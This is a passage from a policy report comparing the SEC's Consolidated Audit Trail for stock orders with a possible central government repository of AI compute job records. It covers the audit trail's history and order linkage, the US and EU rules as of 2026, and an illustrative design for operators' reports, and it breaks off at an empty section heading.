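# The Consolidated Audit Trail as a model for a central repository of compute records

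## What is being compared: records of stock orders and records of computing jobs

The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) is a US database of orders in listed stocks and stock options. Brokers and exchanges report every order to it, along with each later change, cancellation and trade, and market regulators can search the reports to follow an order from one firm to the next. US regulators also run an older system, electronic blue sheets (EBS), in which brokers keep their own trading and customer records and send them to regulators on request. The two systems have operated side by side for several years, so the United States has experience with both ways of giving regulators access to private firms' records.

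A government that wants to oversee large computing jobs faces the same choice. Developers train advanced AI models on thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months, and the companies that run the data centers know which customer used which chips and when. The government could have those companies send their records to one central store, or it could leave the records where they are and ask for particular ones. How well the CAT can serve as a model for the central store depends on how similar the two kinds of record are and on what regulators would do with them.

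### Who takes part in a stock trade

Investors, from individuals to pension funds, normally send their orders to a broker, a firm licensed to trade on behalf of others, rather than directly to a stock exchange. The broker decides where to send each order next and usually splits up large ones. It may send parts of an order to different exchanges, pass another part to a second broker, lower the price on a part that nobody has taken, and cancel whatever remains at the end of the day. Options, which give their holder the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price until a fixed date, trade in much the same way.

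The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) is the federal regulator of these markets, but the law gives much of the daily policing to self-regulatory organizations (SROs), which are legally required to supervise their own members. The SROs include every stock and options exchange, as well as the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises US brokers. An exchange is therefore a business that earns fees from the brokers it supervises.

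An audit trail is a chronological record from which an outsider can reconstruct what happened without relying on the memory or honesty of the people involved. In the stock market, its main use is to find misconduct that looks innocent when each part is seen alone. Suppose a trader places large sell orders through one broker to push the price down, without intending to sell. The trader then buys at the lower price through a second broker and cancels the sell orders. The first broker sees some cancelled orders, which are common, and the second sees an ordinary purchase. The pattern is visible only to someone who can join the two brokers' reports and tell that the same trader was behind both. Joining reports this way is called linkage, and it is the main benefit to a regulator of having the reports in one place.

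### What a compute operator already records

A compute operator is a company that runs a large data center or cluster of AI chips, for its own work or for customers who rent the chips over the internet. Operators keep extensive records for ordinary business reasons. A program called a scheduler assigns chips to each job and logs when the job starts and stops. The billing system records the customer's name, what hardware they rented and for how many hours. An inventory lists the chips and where they are. Operators also collect telemetry, which is frequent automatic readings of power, network traffic and chip utilization that engineers use to find faults and plan capacity.

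An operator could use the first few of these to put together a job record, an entry that lists who ran a computing job, which chips it used and how many, and when it started and ended. The example below is invented.

| Field | Entry | Where the operator would get it |
|---|---|---|
| Job number | 0041877 | Scheduler |
| Operator and site | Example Cloud, Ohio | Inventory |
| Customer | Sample Models Inc., account 55120 | Billing |
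| Chip type | AI accelerator, peak speed 10¹⁵ operations per second | Inventory |
| Number of chips | 24,000 | Scheduler |
| Start | March 2, 2026, 06:00 UTC | Scheduler |
| End | May 11, 2026, 06:00 UTC | Scheduler |
| Chip-hours | 40,320,000 | Billing |
| Stated purpose | Training a language model | Customer's declaration |

Real records would be a little messier than this one. Chips fail during long training runs and engineers restart the work, so one run would probably leave many records with the same customer and overlapping sets of chips. The operator would also have to ask the customer for the record's last entry, because cloud services generally prevent the operator from looking at a customer's code or data.

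Even so, a few lines like these are enough to calculate the most computation the job could have performed. Regulators measure the size of a training run in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed and by the 70 days of the job gives a maximum of about 1.45 × 10²⁶ operations. Several US proposals set their threshold at 10²⁶, so the job record shows that the run might have crossed it, but not whether it did. Chips rarely work at their peak for long, and at 40 percent of peak the total falls to about 5.8 × 10²⁵, well under the threshold.

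To settle the matter, an investigator would need telemetry. Readings of chip utilization would give a better estimate of the total and can help distinguish kinds of work. Large-scale training tends to keep chips steadily busy, with heavy traffic among them and little to the outside world, whereas a model answering users' questions has to communicate with those users. But telemetry takes far more storage than job records. One reading per chip every ten seconds would produce about 14.5 billion readings for this one job, compared with a single row for the job record. Telemetry can also expose more about how a developer works. Because a proposal to collect "compute records" can mean either job records or telemetry, the two need to be treated separately.

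There is no agreed format for either. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, has suggested that compute providers issue usage reports in a standard form so that customers who rent from several providers can compare and add up their usage more easily. A standard form would also help a regulator add up one customer's usage across providers.

### Why a regulator might want these records

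The most direct use of job records is to find training runs above a size set by law. If a law attaches duties to any run of more than 10²⁶ operations, someone has to know that the run took place, and a developer who wants to avoid the duties has no reason to report it. At least when the developer rents its chips, the job records come from a different company, the operator, so they can also be used to check what the developer declares. For example, if a developer reported that it trained several small models rather than one large one, that account could be checked against the operator's records.

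Records are also useful after something has gone wrong, when an investigator may need to establish who was using a cluster on a given date, long after the job has ended. The hardware itself can be the subject of the inquiry. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes congressional hearings in early December 2026 at which members questioned Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, about the diversion of Nvidia chips to China through a company called Megaspeed. Senator Elizabeth Warren pressed him on whether he had really counted every chip shipped there. Job records alone would not resolve that dispute, which is about inventory, but a chip that never appears in any job at its supposed location would be worth asking about.

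In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues (2024) argued that a regulator who knows where the chips are and who owns them has only limited information about how they are used, and that reports of large compute usage from cloud providers could fill the gap. They noted that a few companies, mainly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, held most of the data centers outside China that could train large models. They also acknowledged that such reporting, however many records it produces, reduces risk only to the extent that the amount of computation is a fair proxy for danger.

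A regulator can get such records in two basic ways. In a central repository, such as the CAT, all firms must send their records to one store that the regulator can access, whether or not anyone suspects them of wrongdoing. In a request-and-response system, each firm holds its own records and supplies specified ones when the regulator asks, as brokers do with the blue sheets. The regulator must then know or guess whom to ask and about what. The two can be combined, for example in a system where a central repository holds a short index of jobs and the operators keep the details.

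### What the law requires in December 2026

No US or EU law appears to require compute operators to routinely report individual computing jobs. The United States came closest in 2023 and 2024, after President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. According to Sastry and colleagues' summary, the order required AI companies to notify the government before the most advanced training runs and to share their safety test results. They also had to disclose large data centers and any large jobs that foreign customers ran in the cloud.

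The Commerce Department began with a mandatory survey of developers in January 2024. That September it proposed a permanent system in the Federal Register (2024). Any US person who conducted a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, or planned one within six months, would have had to notify the department by email every quarter. The same rule would have applied to anyone who acquired a computing cluster with a theoretical peak above 10²⁰ operations per second and fast enough connections between its machines. The department would then have sent detailed questions on matters such as cybersecurity, ownership of the finished model and safety test results, and allowed 30 days for answers. A company with nothing further to report would have had to confirm this each quarter for seven quarters before it could stop.

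This was a small system, since the department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that all new respondents together would spend about 5,000 hours a year on the survey. It called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for comments on how to collect and store it, so at the proposal stage it had not settled the design of any database.

The rule also fell short of a system of job records, because only the developer who conducted a training run had to report it. An operator who rented out the chips would have reported that a large enough cluster existed, but not what its customers did there. A training run could also be large enough to report even if the cluster it ran on was not. At the chip speed in the invented example, a cluster needs about 100,000 chips to reach the reporting threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second. A customer with 24,000 chips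 running at 40 percent of peak would pass the training threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about four months, on a cluster roughly a quarter of the reportable size. If that customer did not report the run, no other report would have revealed the omission.

A Commerce proposal from early 2024 would have filled part of the gap for foreign users by requiring US cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report when those customers trained large models. Neither proposal appears to have become a final rule. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, which removed the instruction on which the quarterly reports depended. That same month, the outgoing administration had issued the AI Diffusion Rule to control exports of AI chips. The rule let chip suppliers exceed the export caps for a large group of middle-tier countries if they met security standards and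 accepted strict reporting rules, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, an entry in a public archive of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as defunct.

State legislatures have since moved ahead of Washington, but with laws about how developers handle risk. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), New York's RAISE Act and a newer Illinois law deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A safety framework is a developer's published account of how it assesses and limits the dangers of its models. The amount of computation helps determine which developers the laws cover, but nobody has to file a log of computing jobs. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds the same emphasis on published safety frameworks in other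 states' bills and in international approaches.

The EU AI Act goes somewhat further on computation. As adopted in 2024, it presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the usual American figure. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. Developers of general-purpose models must also keep technical documentation, including the computing resources used in training, and supply it to the Commission's AI Office on request. This is a small request-and-response system, though again the developer keeps the records rather than the compute operator.

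When data center operators report as operators, they report mostly on energy. The EU requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing capacity to report figures such as energy consumption, data traffic and the use of waste heat. In the United States, a bill from Representatives Nanette Barragán and Don Beyer would make AI data centers above 50 megawatts report their environmental footprint to the Environmental Protection Agency every year (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory*, 2026). These measures show that legislators are willing to put reporting duties on data centers, but an annual energy total does not identify a customer or a job.

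Three larger proposals were before Congress at the start of December 2026, and none had become law. Hashim and colleagues report that all three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, with a program to evaluate advanced AI and the power to block dangerous models.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the July version, which Trahan has since revised. That version covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, and it included a public registry of large developers but not of their training runs. The very largest developers would have had to hire a licensed outside body to assess their safety measures. That body would have had access to their unredacted records at any time, but the records would have stayed with the developers.

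Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3. It would create a licensing system requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The third proposal, the SAFE AI Act, first appeared as an outline in November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists safety frameworks, incident reporting and greater transparency among the act's requirements. A discussion draft followed, which would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The clause most relevant to compute records, according to Hashim and colleagues, would allow the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a body within the Commerce Department, to require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Computing power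 is the most obvious such input and probably the easiest to count. A regulator could hardly enforce a limit on it without some record of how much each company had used, though the evaluators might simply read that record on the company's premises.

Published descriptions of the three bills do not mention any requirement for compute operators to file job records. This finding is provisional because bill texts often contain record-keeping clauses that summaries leave out, and these texts are still changing.

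### Whether anyone has proposed a central store

Nobody appears to have proposed a central repository of computing job records in print, or to have offered the CAT as a model for one. Sastry and colleagues come closest, suggesting that cloud providers report large compute usage to regulators. This would give the government some information, but nothing close to a complete, searchable history of jobs. Writing on AI does use the phrase "audit trail", but in a different sense. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that organizations keep better internal records of which version of a model was in use, what data influenced it and who approved its release. These records would help an investigator who already knew which organization to examine.

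The case for a CAT of computing therefore rests on an analogy that holds only in part. A stock order can last a fraction of a second and pass through several firms, none of which sees the whole path, whereas a training run lasts weeks and may never leave one building. If the Commerce Department's 2024 estimate was right, so few companies were above its thresholds that an official could have contacted each one directly, and it is unclear what a database would add. One possible use is identifying jobs split between operators. Suppose the customer in the invented record had rented 12,000 chips from each of two operators, under two company names. Each operator would have a record of a job that could not have reached 10²⁶ operations, and no reason to think that the other half existed.

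## How the Consolidated Audit Trail records and links every order

Before the CAT, several audit trails each covered part of the market, and nobody had a reliable way to combine them. Stock regulators had much the same difficulty as an official who can see only half of a split computing job.

### The audit trails before the CAT

The main audit trails for stocks and options both grew out of settlements with the SEC, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026). A 1996 settlement required FINRA's predecessor to build the Order Audit Trail System (OATS), a time-ordered record of orders and trades in stocks listed on Nasdaq. In 2000 a group of options exchanges had to build a counterpart, the Consolidated Options Audit Trail System (COATS). FINRA later extended OATS to all exchange-listed stocks, and many exchanges also kept their own audit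 trails.

The SEC's *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012), the release that adopted the rule behind the CAT, describes how poorly these systems fit together. OATS collected brokers' reports but not activity on the exchanges. It also left out options and the orders that market makers (firms that stand ready to buy and sell all day) placed for their own accounts. FINRA obtained data from some exchanges to fill the gaps, but about 2 percent of the OATS records of exchange orders had no match in that data. Each options exchange kept its COATS records in a different format. The audit trails generally identified the broker handling an order but not the customer behind it. SEC staff had no direct access to the trails and could wait days or weeks for a response to a request.

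Errors between firms were a particular weakness of OATS. FINRA ran more than 152 checks on each event and rejected almost 425,000 reports a day, which brokers then had to correct, but these corrections only made each broker's own file consistent. If one broker reported sending an order to another and the other reported nothing, FINRA marked the record as unmatched and neither firm had to fix it. About 0.5 percent of each day's events stayed unmatched in the winter of 2011–12, and more than twice that share did over a longer period of 26 months. The share was small, but a regulator needs the records of orders passing between firms to follow a scheme across several brokers.

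### The flash crash of May 2010

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average and other broad stock indexes fell about 5 percent in five minutes and then rebounded. More than 300 stocks and exchange-traded funds fell by over 60 percent, and some shares that had been trading at $30 or more sold for a penny. To find out why, SEC economists wanted to rebuild the order books of thousands of stocks. An order book lists the unfilled offers to buy and sell at each price, so it would have shown when the buyers disappeared.

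The staff first tried to combine OATS with the exchanges' audit trails. The SEC reported that they could not remove duplicate orders or put events from different sources in the right sequence, so they instead used order-book data from four exchanges, which contained more than 5.3 billion records. The work took nearly five months and still captured only an estimated 90 percent of the day's trades and orders. Meanwhile, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures, had finished a detailed analysis of the main stock-index futures contract by early July. That contract traded on a single exchange, so the commission's staff had only one order book to study.

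The SEC argued that a consolidated audit trail would have made the stock analysis much quicker. It probably would have, but the final report depended on whether buyers had disappeared first from the futures market or from the stock market. The CAT does not cover futures, so staff would still have had to align its records with another agency's.

### From the rule to a working system

The SEC proposed the CAT on May 26, 2010, less than three weeks after the crash, and adopted it as Rule 613 in July 2012. The rule ordered the SROs to write a joint plan for the database and submit it to the SEC for approval.

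By then the SEC had dropped several demands that brokers and exchanges considered too expensive or too rigid. Firms would report by 8 a.m. the next trading day rather than in real time. They could use more than one data format, as long as the repository could give regulators the data in a single format. The concession that shaped the CAT most was dropping the demand that every order carry one identification number from start to finish. Each firm could keep its own numbering, and the repository, rather than the firms, would work out afterward which records belonged together.

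The SEC approved the CAT plan on November 15, 2016. In January 2017 the SROs chose Thesys Technologies, a trading technology company, as the first contractor, but the exchanges started reporting a year after their first deadline, in November 2017. In early 2019, before brokers had begun to report, the SROs replaced Thesys with FINRA, whose subsidiary FINRA CAT still runs the system. In April 2020 the SEC let brokers start in five phases, and ION's *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2023) dates the first transaction reports to that year. According to Exegy's *Navigating Consolidated Audit Trail*, small brokers had until December 13, 2021 to report stock and option orders, and all brokers had until July 11, 2022 to report customer and account information.

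The planned dates below follow from Rule 613, which gave the SROs 270 days to write the plan. After the plan was approved, exchanges had one year to begin reporting, large brokers had two years, and small brokers had three.

| Step | Planned | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| SROs submit a plan | April 2013 | September 2014 |
| Exchanges begin reporting | November 2017 | November 2018 |
| Large brokers begin reporting | November 2018 | June 2020 |
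| Last small brokers begin reporting | November 2019 | December 2021 |
| SROs declare the CAT fully implemented | November 2019, the last of the rule's deadlines | July 2024 |

The whole process took 12 years from the rule's adoption. FINRA retired OATS in September 2021, after deciding that the CAT's data were good enough, but COATS and the blue sheets remain in use. A repository of computing jobs would have far fewer reporting firms and much simpler records, so it could presumably start sooner. But the CAT's schedule is a reason not to assume that one new system will quickly replace several old ones.

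### Who reports, and what they report

The 26 exchanges, FINRA and every broker that belongs to any of them report to the Consolidated Audit Trail. Investors file nothing. When one firm sends an order to another, the sender must report a route and the receiver an acceptance. Some trading firms want to end this double reporting for orders sent to exchanges, and the SEC asked for comments in April 2026 on whether reports from one side would be enough. The second report costs money, but it lets FINRA CAT detect a missing or incorrect record when a route has no matching acceptance. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal for large training runs did not include a second report of this kind.

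Every action on an order produces a separate record. These actions include new orders, routes, acceptances, changes, cancellations and trades, as well as steps inside a broker, such as passing an order to another desk or allocating shares to customers' accounts. The official guide for brokers, the CAT NMS Plan's *CAT Industry Member Reporting Scenarios* (2025), is more than 800 pages long and covers many situations, including trades negotiated by phone, fractions of shares, reinvested dividends and orders entered in the wrong account. Much of the CAT's complexity comes from this variety in how brokers handle orders, and job records would have little of that variety.

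The guide's simplest example is a broker's record of a new order. It gives the date and time, the stock, whether the order is to buy or sell, the price, the quantity and how long the order stays open. It also contains two codes that the broker creates, an order number and a Firm Designated ID (FDID), which stands for the trading account. An FDID identifies an account only within one broker, so the CAT uses a separate customer code to identify the same investor at several firms. A route record repeats the order number and adds the sender, the destination and a new number for that route.

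Because data can be submitted in different formats, FINRA CAT has to convert it into a common form. In the experience of SEC staff, this can cause problems later, when regulators process and interpret the data. The SEC has asked whether everyone should instead report in an existing industry standard such as FIX, the message format that many trading firms already use. A regulator that wanted computing job records would face the same choice at the start.

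### Keeping the clocks together

Records from different firms are hard to put in sequence if the firms' clocks differ. FINRA's *Consolidated Audit Trail* therefore lists clock synchronization and time stamps among brokers' duties, along with reporting. A broker's computer clocks must stay within 50 milliseconds of the National Institute of Standards and Technology's time, according to CertFuel's *Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT)*, a study guide for a licensing exam. Clocks for manual orders, such as those taken over the phone, must stay within one second. The CAT plan sets a limit of 100 microseconds for exchanges.

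Even 50 milliseconds is a long time in electronic trading. In the official guide's simplest example, a broker creates an order and routes it to an exchange 100 microseconds later. Two brokers' clocks can each be within the limit and still differ by 100 milliseconds, a thousand times as long. An order may therefore appear to reach the second broker before the first one sent it. Regulators can still tell from the identifiers in the two records that the route came first, but for unrelated orders at the two brokers they have only the time stamps. Computing jobs that run for days or weeks would need far less precision.

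### How one order becomes one history

FINRA CAT links records by a method known in the CAT plan as a "daisy chain". Each record shares an identifier with the one before it, and FINRA CAT follows these identifiers from the customer's first instruction to the last trade or cancellation.

Suppose a customer asks Broker A to buy 5,000 shares of a company at no more than $10 each. Broker A sends 2,000 to Exchange 1 and 3,000 to Exchange 2. Exchange 1 fills its part at once. Exchange 2 finds sellers for only 1,200 shares, and the customer cancels the remaining 1,800 twelve minutes after placing the order. This invented, slightly simplified example follows the pattern of those in the official guide.

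| Record | Time | Filed by | Event | Shares | Identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:30:00.234 | Broker A | New order | 5,000 | Order A-100, account INS002 |
| 2 | 10:30:00.235 | Broker A | Route to Exchange 1 | 2,000 | Order A-100, route R-1 |
| 3 | 10:30:00.235 | Broker A | Route to Exchange 2 | 3,000 | Order A-100, route R-2 |
| 4 | 10:30:00.236 | Exchange 1 | Order accepted | 2,000 | Route R-1, order X-710 |
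| 5 | 10:30:00.236 | Exchange 2 | Order accepted | 3,000 | Route R-2, order Y-385 |
| 6 | 10:30:00.240 | Exchange 1 | Trade | 2,000 | Order X-710 |
| 7 | 10:31:12.508 | Exchange 2 | Trade | 1,200 | Order Y-385 |
| 8 | 10:42:05.101 | Broker A | Route to Exchange 2 cancelled | 1,800 | Order A-100, route R-2 |
| 9 | 10:42:05.103 | Exchange 2 | Order cancelled | 1,800 | Order Y-385 |
| 10 | 10:42:05.105 | Broker A | Order cancelled | 1,800 | Order A-100 |

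Several identifiers link the ten records, because no single one appears in all of them as reported. Broker A's order number, A-100, links its new order to both routes and to the cancellation. Route number R-1 appears in both Broker A's report and Exchange 1's acceptance, which links the broker's records to the exchange's. Exchange 1 also assigns the order its own number, X-710, which links the acceptance to the trade. R-2 and Y-385 link the records from Exchange 2 in the same way. FINRA CAT then adds one new number, the CAT-Order-ID, to all ten records, so a regulator can search for that number and retrieve the order's whole history. The 2,000 and 1,200 shares bought and the 1,800 cancelled add up to the original 5,000.

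Different brokers might use the same route number on the same day, so a route record also carries the stock, the date and standardized codes for the sender and the destination to prevent false matches. In a longer chain, taken from the CAT NMS Plan's examples, a broker passes part of an order to a second broker, which assigns a new order number and sends it to an exchange under a new route number. On some trading venues, a trade record lists both the buy order and the sell order, which links the histories of two customers' orders.

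When a link fails, FINRA CAT reports an error and the firms must fix it by correcting the identifier or filing the missing record. This is an improvement on OATS, under which mismatches between firms stayed in the data.

The SEC allows some links to be missing. A broker may combine several customers' orders into one order of its own, called a representative order. If its order-taking and trading systems are not connected, it may be unable to report which customer orders it combined. The SEC exempts such brokers from reporting these links and has repeatedly extended the exemption. Successive editions of the guide gave its end date as July 2023, July 2024, January 2025 and July 2025, and the SEC has since extended it to 2028, according to *SEC Extends Temporary Exemptive Relief for CAT NMS Plan Requirements*. Since December 2024, FINRA CAT has also not had to link market makers' options quotes,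 which they update in enormous numbers.

The daisy chain would be much less useful for computing jobs, because it works only where one firm hands something to another. Two operators that each host half of a split training run pass nothing to each other, so their records would have no route number in common. A central repository could connect the records only by recognizing that both operators served the same customer, which makes the CAT's customer code more relevant to finding split training runs than its linkage of orders.

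### From the trade to the linked record

FINRA CAT needs several days to turn the reports into finished histories. The table shows the timetable for an order placed on a Monday in a week without holidays. All times are Eastern, and T stands for the trading day.

| Deadline | Day | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| T+1, 8 a.m. | Tuesday | Brokers and exchanges file their reports |
| T+1, noon | Tuesday | FINRA CAT completes its first checks and tells firms about errors |
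| T+2, 8 a.m. | Wednesday | Regulators get access to the raw, unlinked data |
| T+3, 8 a.m. | Thursday | Firms file their corrections |
| T+6, 8 a.m. | Tuesday of the following week | Regulators get the corrected and linked data |

In an order of March 27, 2026, the SEC (2026) moved the final deadline from T+5 to T+6 as part of a package of cost-cutting measures. The order also made permanent a larger change that the SEC had first allowed in September 2025. Regulators used to receive a provisional set of linked data by 9 p.m. on the day after the trade, but FINRA CAT now produces it only on request, usually within about 14 hours and at an estimated cost of $8,000 to $12,000 each time. The SROs had told the SEC that they relied on the final data and did not need the provisional set. They had proposed that only senior SEC officers could request it, but the SEC rejected that limit and also let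 the SROs' regulatory staff make requests.

The SEC defended the slower timetable by pointing out that OATS data had not been available until T+8. But in 2012 the SEC reported that FINRA typically began its surveillance across firms five business days after it received the OATS data, which is roughly when linked CAT data arrive now. On that measure the CAT is hardly faster than its predecessor, and its advantage is that it covers all the exchanges, and options as well as stocks, in one linked record. A regulator of AI training could tolerate such a delay more easily, since a ten-week run is still in its early stages after six days.

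The March 2026 order also shortened how long the CAT must keep its data. FINRA CAT may now delete most records after three years, market makers' option quotes after six months and intermediate working data after 15 days. Rule 613 had required five years. Three years might be too short for records of compute jobs, because a model can stay in use long after its training run ends, and investigators may still have reasons to ask about that training.

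Other changes in 2026 reduced what the CAT collects. In January the SEC ended the collection of customers' names and addresses. It also permanently excused firms from reporting electronic replies to requests for price quotes if the requester cannot accept them immediately. The CAT NMS Plan's *Monthly CAT Update Newsletter* (2026) announced new technical specifications in April that removed this requirement. That month the SEC also opened a review of the whole system and asked, among many other things, whether it should replace the CAT with a different audit trail.

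### Who may search the data, and for what

Only authorized regulatory staff at the SEC and the SROs can search the CAT. Rule 613 gives them access for "regulatory and oversight responsibilities" under the securities laws. This direct access is new for the SEC, which previously had to request OATS data from FINRA. Staff with a specific regulatory purpose can use the customer code to follow one customer's trading across brokers, but they have to ask a broker separately for the customer's identity.

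Regulators routinely use CAT data for surveillance, and Rule 613 requires the SROs to build it into their surveillance systems. Investigators use the records of routes, changes and cancellations to look for layering and spoofing, which rely on orders that the trader never intends to have filled. Blue sheets don't show these orders because they contain only completed trades. Customer codes also help by separating each customer's orders. The SEC explained in 2012 that when a surveillance program has only a broker's combined orders, the innocent trading of many customers can look like manipulation, and one customer's manipulation can be hidden among the other customers' orders.

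The SEC also expected the CAT to help regulators choose which brokers to examine, for instance by finding those whose customers place unusually many orders for each trade. The agency was receiving more than 200 tips and complaints about market activity a month, and staff could use the data to decide quickly which ones deserved an investigation. Researchers at the agency also wanted better evidence for new rules. In studies of high-frequency trading, in which computers place and cancel orders within fractions of a second, researchers had been unable to identify precisely which traders were doing it.

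The CAT is now too slow for one of the purposes the SEC gave in 2012, which was to catch traders who make a quick illegal profit and move the money abroad as soon as their trades settle. Settlement then took three days, and if an SRO spotted the scheme in time, the SEC could ask for a freeze on the account. Most US stock trades have settled in one day since May 2024, but regulators don't get even the raw CAT data until the second day.

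## The case for a central repository of compute records

In 2012 the SEC judged existing trading records by four qualities it wanted from the CAT: accuracy, completeness, accessibility and timeliness. Records were accurate if the data about an order or trade were correct, and complete if they covered all the activity of interest in enough detail. They were accessible if every regulator who needed the data could obtain and combine them without great effort. Timeliness covered both the wait for the data and the time it took to make them usable. The SEC found that every existing source fell short on at least one of these qualities.

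These qualities also make the best case for sending compute records to a single government repository. Researchers who want cloud companies to keep records for governments have made several parts of this argument, although most would not go as far as a full repository.

### Seeing every operator at once

A regulator that relies on requests has to decide whom to ask before it knows what it will find. With the blue sheets, for example, the SEC thought that reconstructing one day's trading in one stock could take hundreds of requests, because many brokers may trade the same stock on the same day. The same customer might also go by different names at different brokers. Regulators generally used the blue sheets only to investigate particular stocks, dates or brokers.

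An AI regulator would have far fewer firms to contact, which weakens this argument but doesn't defeat it. Suppose an official emailed the ten largest operators every month, asked how many chip-hours each big customer had used, and kept the replies. After a year the official would have a central database, with records in ten different formats. A regulator can do without such a database if it only investigates known incidents, but one that wants to watch continuously for large training runs will end up with some version of it and may as well design it properly.

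Operators could in principle compare customer lists to catch customers who spread their purchases across several operators. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) supports this but warns that US antitrust law might restrict such sharing between competitors. It suggests official guidance, new legislation or cryptographic methods as possible solutions. A government repository would largely avoid the problem, because no operator would have to show its customers to a rival.

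Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, also argued that providers' reports must follow a standard form and that someone must add them up across providers, or developers could escape regulation by splitting their work. Their proposal differed from a CAT in that providers would often keep the records themselves and release them only under existing legal powers, although regulators might require automatic reports in cases such as large training runs.

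### Searching without warning anyone

Before the CAT, regulators who wanted to know whether a broker was worth examining might have to ask that broker for its data and for help understanding it. The SEC complained mainly that this work was wasted if the suspicion turned out to be unfounded, which it could. But the broker also learned from the request that regulators were looking at it. The CAT lets regulators decide whom to examine before they contact anyone.

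A developer who learned of an inquiry could stop a training run or move the rest of it abroad. A regulator can request records from a cloud company without telling the customer, and a law could forbid the company to tell the customer. But many leading developers run their own data centers or have close financial ties to the companies that do. The regulator cannot keep a request secret from a developer that runs the data center itself. Heim and colleagues warned that developers and providers with close ties have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports.

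### A copy the operator cannot change

The best argument for keeping a copy of compute records elsewhere is that some developers run their own data centers. The only record of a training run may be on the developer's own servers until someone asks for it. By then, the company has some idea of what the investigation is about and could edit the record, or an employee may have deleted it months earlier to save space. If the company had to file the record the day after the job started, it would commit to an account before it knew which details would matter. It could still file a correction later, but the repository would keep the original.

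A central repository could not ensure that an operator's original records were true. If an operator lied from the start, the repository would preserve the lie, but investigators could compare that fixed account with electricity use, chip purchases and what employees say. The SEC accepted a similar limit on the CAT. It expected regulators to request data from a firm if its actual trading seemed to differ from the central record, and to keep requesting details that the CAT did not store.

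*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to put stronger evidence outside the operator's control. An outside verifier captures all data entering or leaving a data center and keeps a time-stamped hash of it, which is a short code calculated from the data that changes if the data changes even slightly. If the verifier later has questions, the operator must show that the jobs it declared match the hashed traffic. This is far more intrusive than a filing requirement, because the verifier needs equipment on the data center's connection to the outside world. The technique also slightly weakens the case for central custody, since a regulator could hash job records and detect later changes while holding only the hashes.

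### What operators would report

No such repository exists, so the design below is an illustration. Operators would report five kinds of event.

| Event | When it occurs | Main contents of the report |
|---|---|---|
| Allocation | The operator reserves chips for a customer | Customer, site, type and number of chips, contract dates |
| Start | A job begins | Job, number of chips, stated purpose |
| Resize | The job gains or loses chips | Job, old and new number of chips |
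| Checkpoint transfer | A partly trained model moves to another operator | Job, sender, receiver, amount of data |
| Stop | The job ends or fails | Job, chip-hours used, reason |

Most of the records would come from the schedulers and billing systems that operators already run. Heim and colleagues judged that customers would find it very difficult or impossible to alter the billing figures for hardware and hours.

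Four identifiers would link the reports. A customer number, the same at every operator, would let the repository add up each customer's compute use. An allocation number would connect jobs to the rental contract, and a job number would connect a job's start to its later changes and its end. If a job failed and restarted, the new record would also carry the old job number. A transfer number would appear in both the sending and receiving operators' reports, much like a route number in the CAT.

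The transfer reports would be the least reliable. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a partly trained model, and training can resume from it somewhere else. Operators meter the data that leaves their clusters but generally can't inspect it, so they would depend on the customer to declare a checkpoint. A customer could hide one by labeling it as something else or sending it in pieces.

The repository would have to collect records of much smaller jobs than the law aims to catch, or it would miss the pieces of a split run. Operators might report every customer that used more than 700,000 chip-hours in a year, or about 320 chips running for 90 days. That is around 1 percent of what a run of 10²⁶ operations needs, so a developer would have to split the run among about 100 operators to stay below the reporting threshold at each one. The threshold should apply to the customer's total use, because a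 customer could otherwise avoid it by dividing its work into many small jobs.

Operators could report events by the next morning, as brokers do, though weekly reports would probably be enough for training runs that last months. They should also file a running total every week for unfinished jobs. Otherwise a job that ran smoothly for 90 days would produce no reports between its start and its end.

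To make omissions easier to detect, each site would file one more line a day accounting for all its chips. The line would give the number working for reported customers, the number working for all smaller customers together, and the number idle or under repair. An operator that trained its own models would have to list itself as a customer. A site with 100,000 chips has 2.4 million chip-hours to account for every day, so an operator that left out a large job would have to falsely count that job's chips in one of the other categories.

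These records would still be fairly easy to falsify. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a similar registry, in which data centers note each workload's type, model, project and size, and finds that operators could probably falsify its entries, for instance by making one workload look like several. The paper also describes a more detailed registry of training transcripts, which include checkpoints, data, settings and everything else an inspector would need to repeat the run. Transcripts would give much better evidence, but the design here leaves them out because they would also contain nearly everything a competitor might want to steal.

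### A training run split three ways

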